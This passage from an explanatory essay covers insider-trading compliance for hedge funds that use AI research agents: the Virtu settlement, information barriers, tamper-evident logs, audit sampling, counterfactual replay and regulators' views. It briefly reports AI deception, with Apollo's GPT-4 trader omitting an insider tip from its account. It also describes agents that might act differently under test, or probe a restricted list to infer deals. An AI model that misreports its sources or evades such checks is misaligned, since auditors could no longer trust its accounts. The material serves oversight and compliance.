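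The SEC didn't claim that anyone did, as Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) points out. It sued over the missing controls and over statements to customers that the controls existed. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, after lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier decision on section 15(g) directly applied, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

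The court entered final judgment on 2 December 2025, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). Virtu Americas agreed, without admitting or denying the allegations, to pay $2.5 million and to obey section 15(g) in future. The SEC dropped its other claims, including everything against the parent company. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Virtu Financial Inc. et al* (2023) lists a 21 November 2025 report of the proposed settlement. Gesmer Updegrove refers to a 2023 settlement, but that was the year of the complaint.

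Because Virtu settled, no court explained what section 15(g) requires. A research agent can easily have the same defect. Engineers often give software an account that can read every shared folder, because that is quicker than working out which ones it needs. If the account can open the deal files, the fund may already have a problem under section 204A, even if the agent has never searched for them.

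An instruction in the agent's prompt may not be enough to fix this. Michael and colleagues suggest also separating data by deal team and contractual restriction, encrypting restricted data separately, and requiring approval before a model uses it. They also warn that a trader who can query the bankers' AI model has bypassed the barrier without opening a file. The statutes require only reasonable controls. Courts judge reasonableness partly by what other firms do, and firms are still developing their practices for AI agents.

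### Records that an auditor can trust

The most useful record is a log of the exact text that reached the model. A list of opened files isn't enough. If the finance director's remark is on page 31 of a transcript and the search tool passed on only the first ten pages, the agent had access to the remark but never read it. A preview in search results can also reveal a confidential figure from a file the agent never opened.

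Neither the traders nor the agent should be able to edit the log. When Ross Frankel, a Drexel trader in the *Teicher* case, heard that the SEC was asking about one of his stocks, he rehearsed "four reasons" for having bought it and asked a colleague to destroy a page from a desk calendar. A fund can make tampering with the log visible by storing with each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. The log will contain every secret the agent has read, so the fund has to restrict access to it as strictly as to the original files.

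Permission records show what each account could open on a given date. Every agent needs its own account and a named employee responsible for it. With a shared login like Virtu's, the record shows that somebody opened the database but not who.

Firms also keep a restricted list of companies whose shares they may not trade, usually because the firm has inside information about those companies. The list is itself valuable information. When Drexel added Republic to its confidential "phantom list", an employee telephoned Teicher, who bought 23,900 shares and made $80,000. An agent that can read such a list, or ask about thousands of companies and note which ones the system blocks, can work out the firm's deals. A separate program should check the agent's finished recommendations against the list and send any match to a compliance officer, without telling the agent why.

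Lawyers can then review a sample of the agent's work, but a purely random sample is poor at finding rare problems. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 reports a year and 20 of them rely on a source it should have referred. The chance that 300 random reports include at least one of the 20 is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ = 45%

Suppose the fund marks 500 reports as risky because they involve expert calls, guessed web addresses or large trades just before an announcement, and 15 of the 20 are among them. A random sample of 150 marked reports has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of those 15. The lawyers should still read some unmarked reports, since the other five are there.

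A compliance officer can test the controls by planting a file about an invented company in a deal folder that research agents have no permission to open. If the file's contents turn up in an agent's log, the barrier has failed. The company should be invented so that nobody trades real shares on a false figure. If the file looks like a test, the model might not open it, which would hide the fault, so an engineer should also try to open the folder using the agent's own account.

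### Running the forecast again

An auditor can find out whether the transcript mattered through counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the agent with one source removed to see whether its conclusion changes. The reruns need the same model version, the same settings and saved copies of all the other sources, because web pages change. No trader should be able to see the results, since half of them will contain the inside information.

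Even with identical inputs, an agent's forecasts vary, because the software chooses words partly at random. Suppose the fund buys whenever the agent forecasts revenue at least 3% above consensus. The auditor runs the agent 400 times with the transcript and 400 times without it. The forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points in both versions:

| | With transcript | Without transcript |
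|---|---|---|
| Average forecast above consensus | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Runs in which the fund would buy | 358 of 400 | 337 of 400 |

The average forecasts differ by 0.2 points, with this standard error:

0.8 × √(1/400 + 1/400) = 0.057 points

The 95% range for the transcript's effect is about 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the auditor had run each version only 20 times and got the same averages, the range would have been −0.3 to 0.7, and the auditor could not have told whether the transcript had any effect. With a single run of each version, the two forecasts would differ by more than one point nearly 40% of the time. A fund could keep rerunning until it got a convenient pair, so the auditor should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

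In this example the fund would probably have bought anyway. The transcript added 21 purchases to the 337 that would have happened without it, or about 6% of the total. A jury applying the Ninth Circuit's test might well decide that the transcript wasn't a significant factor. The result would help the defense much less under the Galleon instruction or Rule 10b5-1.

These figures could also be misleading, because a source can influence what an agent looks for next. Suppose the finance director mentioned strong delivery orders, and the agent then found six public sources about deliveries. If the auditor removes only the transcript, those six sources still affect the forecast. A better replay restarts the agent just before it opened the transcript and lets it search again without the transcript. If the average forecast then falls to 3.1%, with the same variation between runs, the fund would buy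 in only about 55% of runs. The transcript would account for nearly 40% of the purchases instead of 6%, even though the evidence it led to was public.

Replay can't show what was in the portfolio manager's mind. If the report quoted the finance director, the manager may have bought because of the quotation, whatever the agent would have forecast without it. Information that a model absorbed in training is also difficult to remove. Gesmer Updegrove notes that models don't record which data influenced a particular output. The auditor could compare the model with a version trained before the confidential memo arrived, but the two versions will usually differ in other ways.

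Asking the agent which sources it relied on would be much easier, but the answer is weak evidence. The model produces its explanation as new text, which may describe a plausible route to the forecast rather than the one it took. The models that Siddiqui and colleagues tested were poor at naming the documents that mattered, and Apollo's GPT-4 trader usually left out the tip. An auditor has good reason to investigate if the agent says it relied on the transcript, but should run the replay even if the agent says it didn't.

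### What regulators had said by December 2026

The main regulators apply their existing rules to firms that use AI agents. None appears to have written an insider trading rule for the agents.

The SEC has said more about catching fraud with AI than about agents that trade on inside information. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency brought only 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, but that its enforcement director, David Woodcock, lists insider trading among the priorities. The SEC still brings some cases over compliance rules. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to spot unusual activity earlier, and expects more frequent document requests with shorter deadlines. A fund that has to piece together an agent's work by hand could struggle to meet those deadlines.

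According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, SEC lawyers are looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and for companies that don't properly disclose their own use of AI. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice provided through AI agents. They also asked who should be accountable, mentioning AI developers as well as brokers.

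FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms but not hedge funds, says its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In its December 2025 oversight report, it warned that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on a regime that makes a named senior manager responsible for each main area of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it fairly clear who is answerable for an agent, whatever the agent intended.

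The European Securities and Markets Authority took a similar view in a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services. It said a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement doesn't cover a hedge fund's research, but the Market Abuse Regulation does, and its civil penalties don't require proof of intent to defraud. If the fund's agent traded on the chain's unreleased results, a European regulator could ask whether the fund ought to have known what its agent had read.
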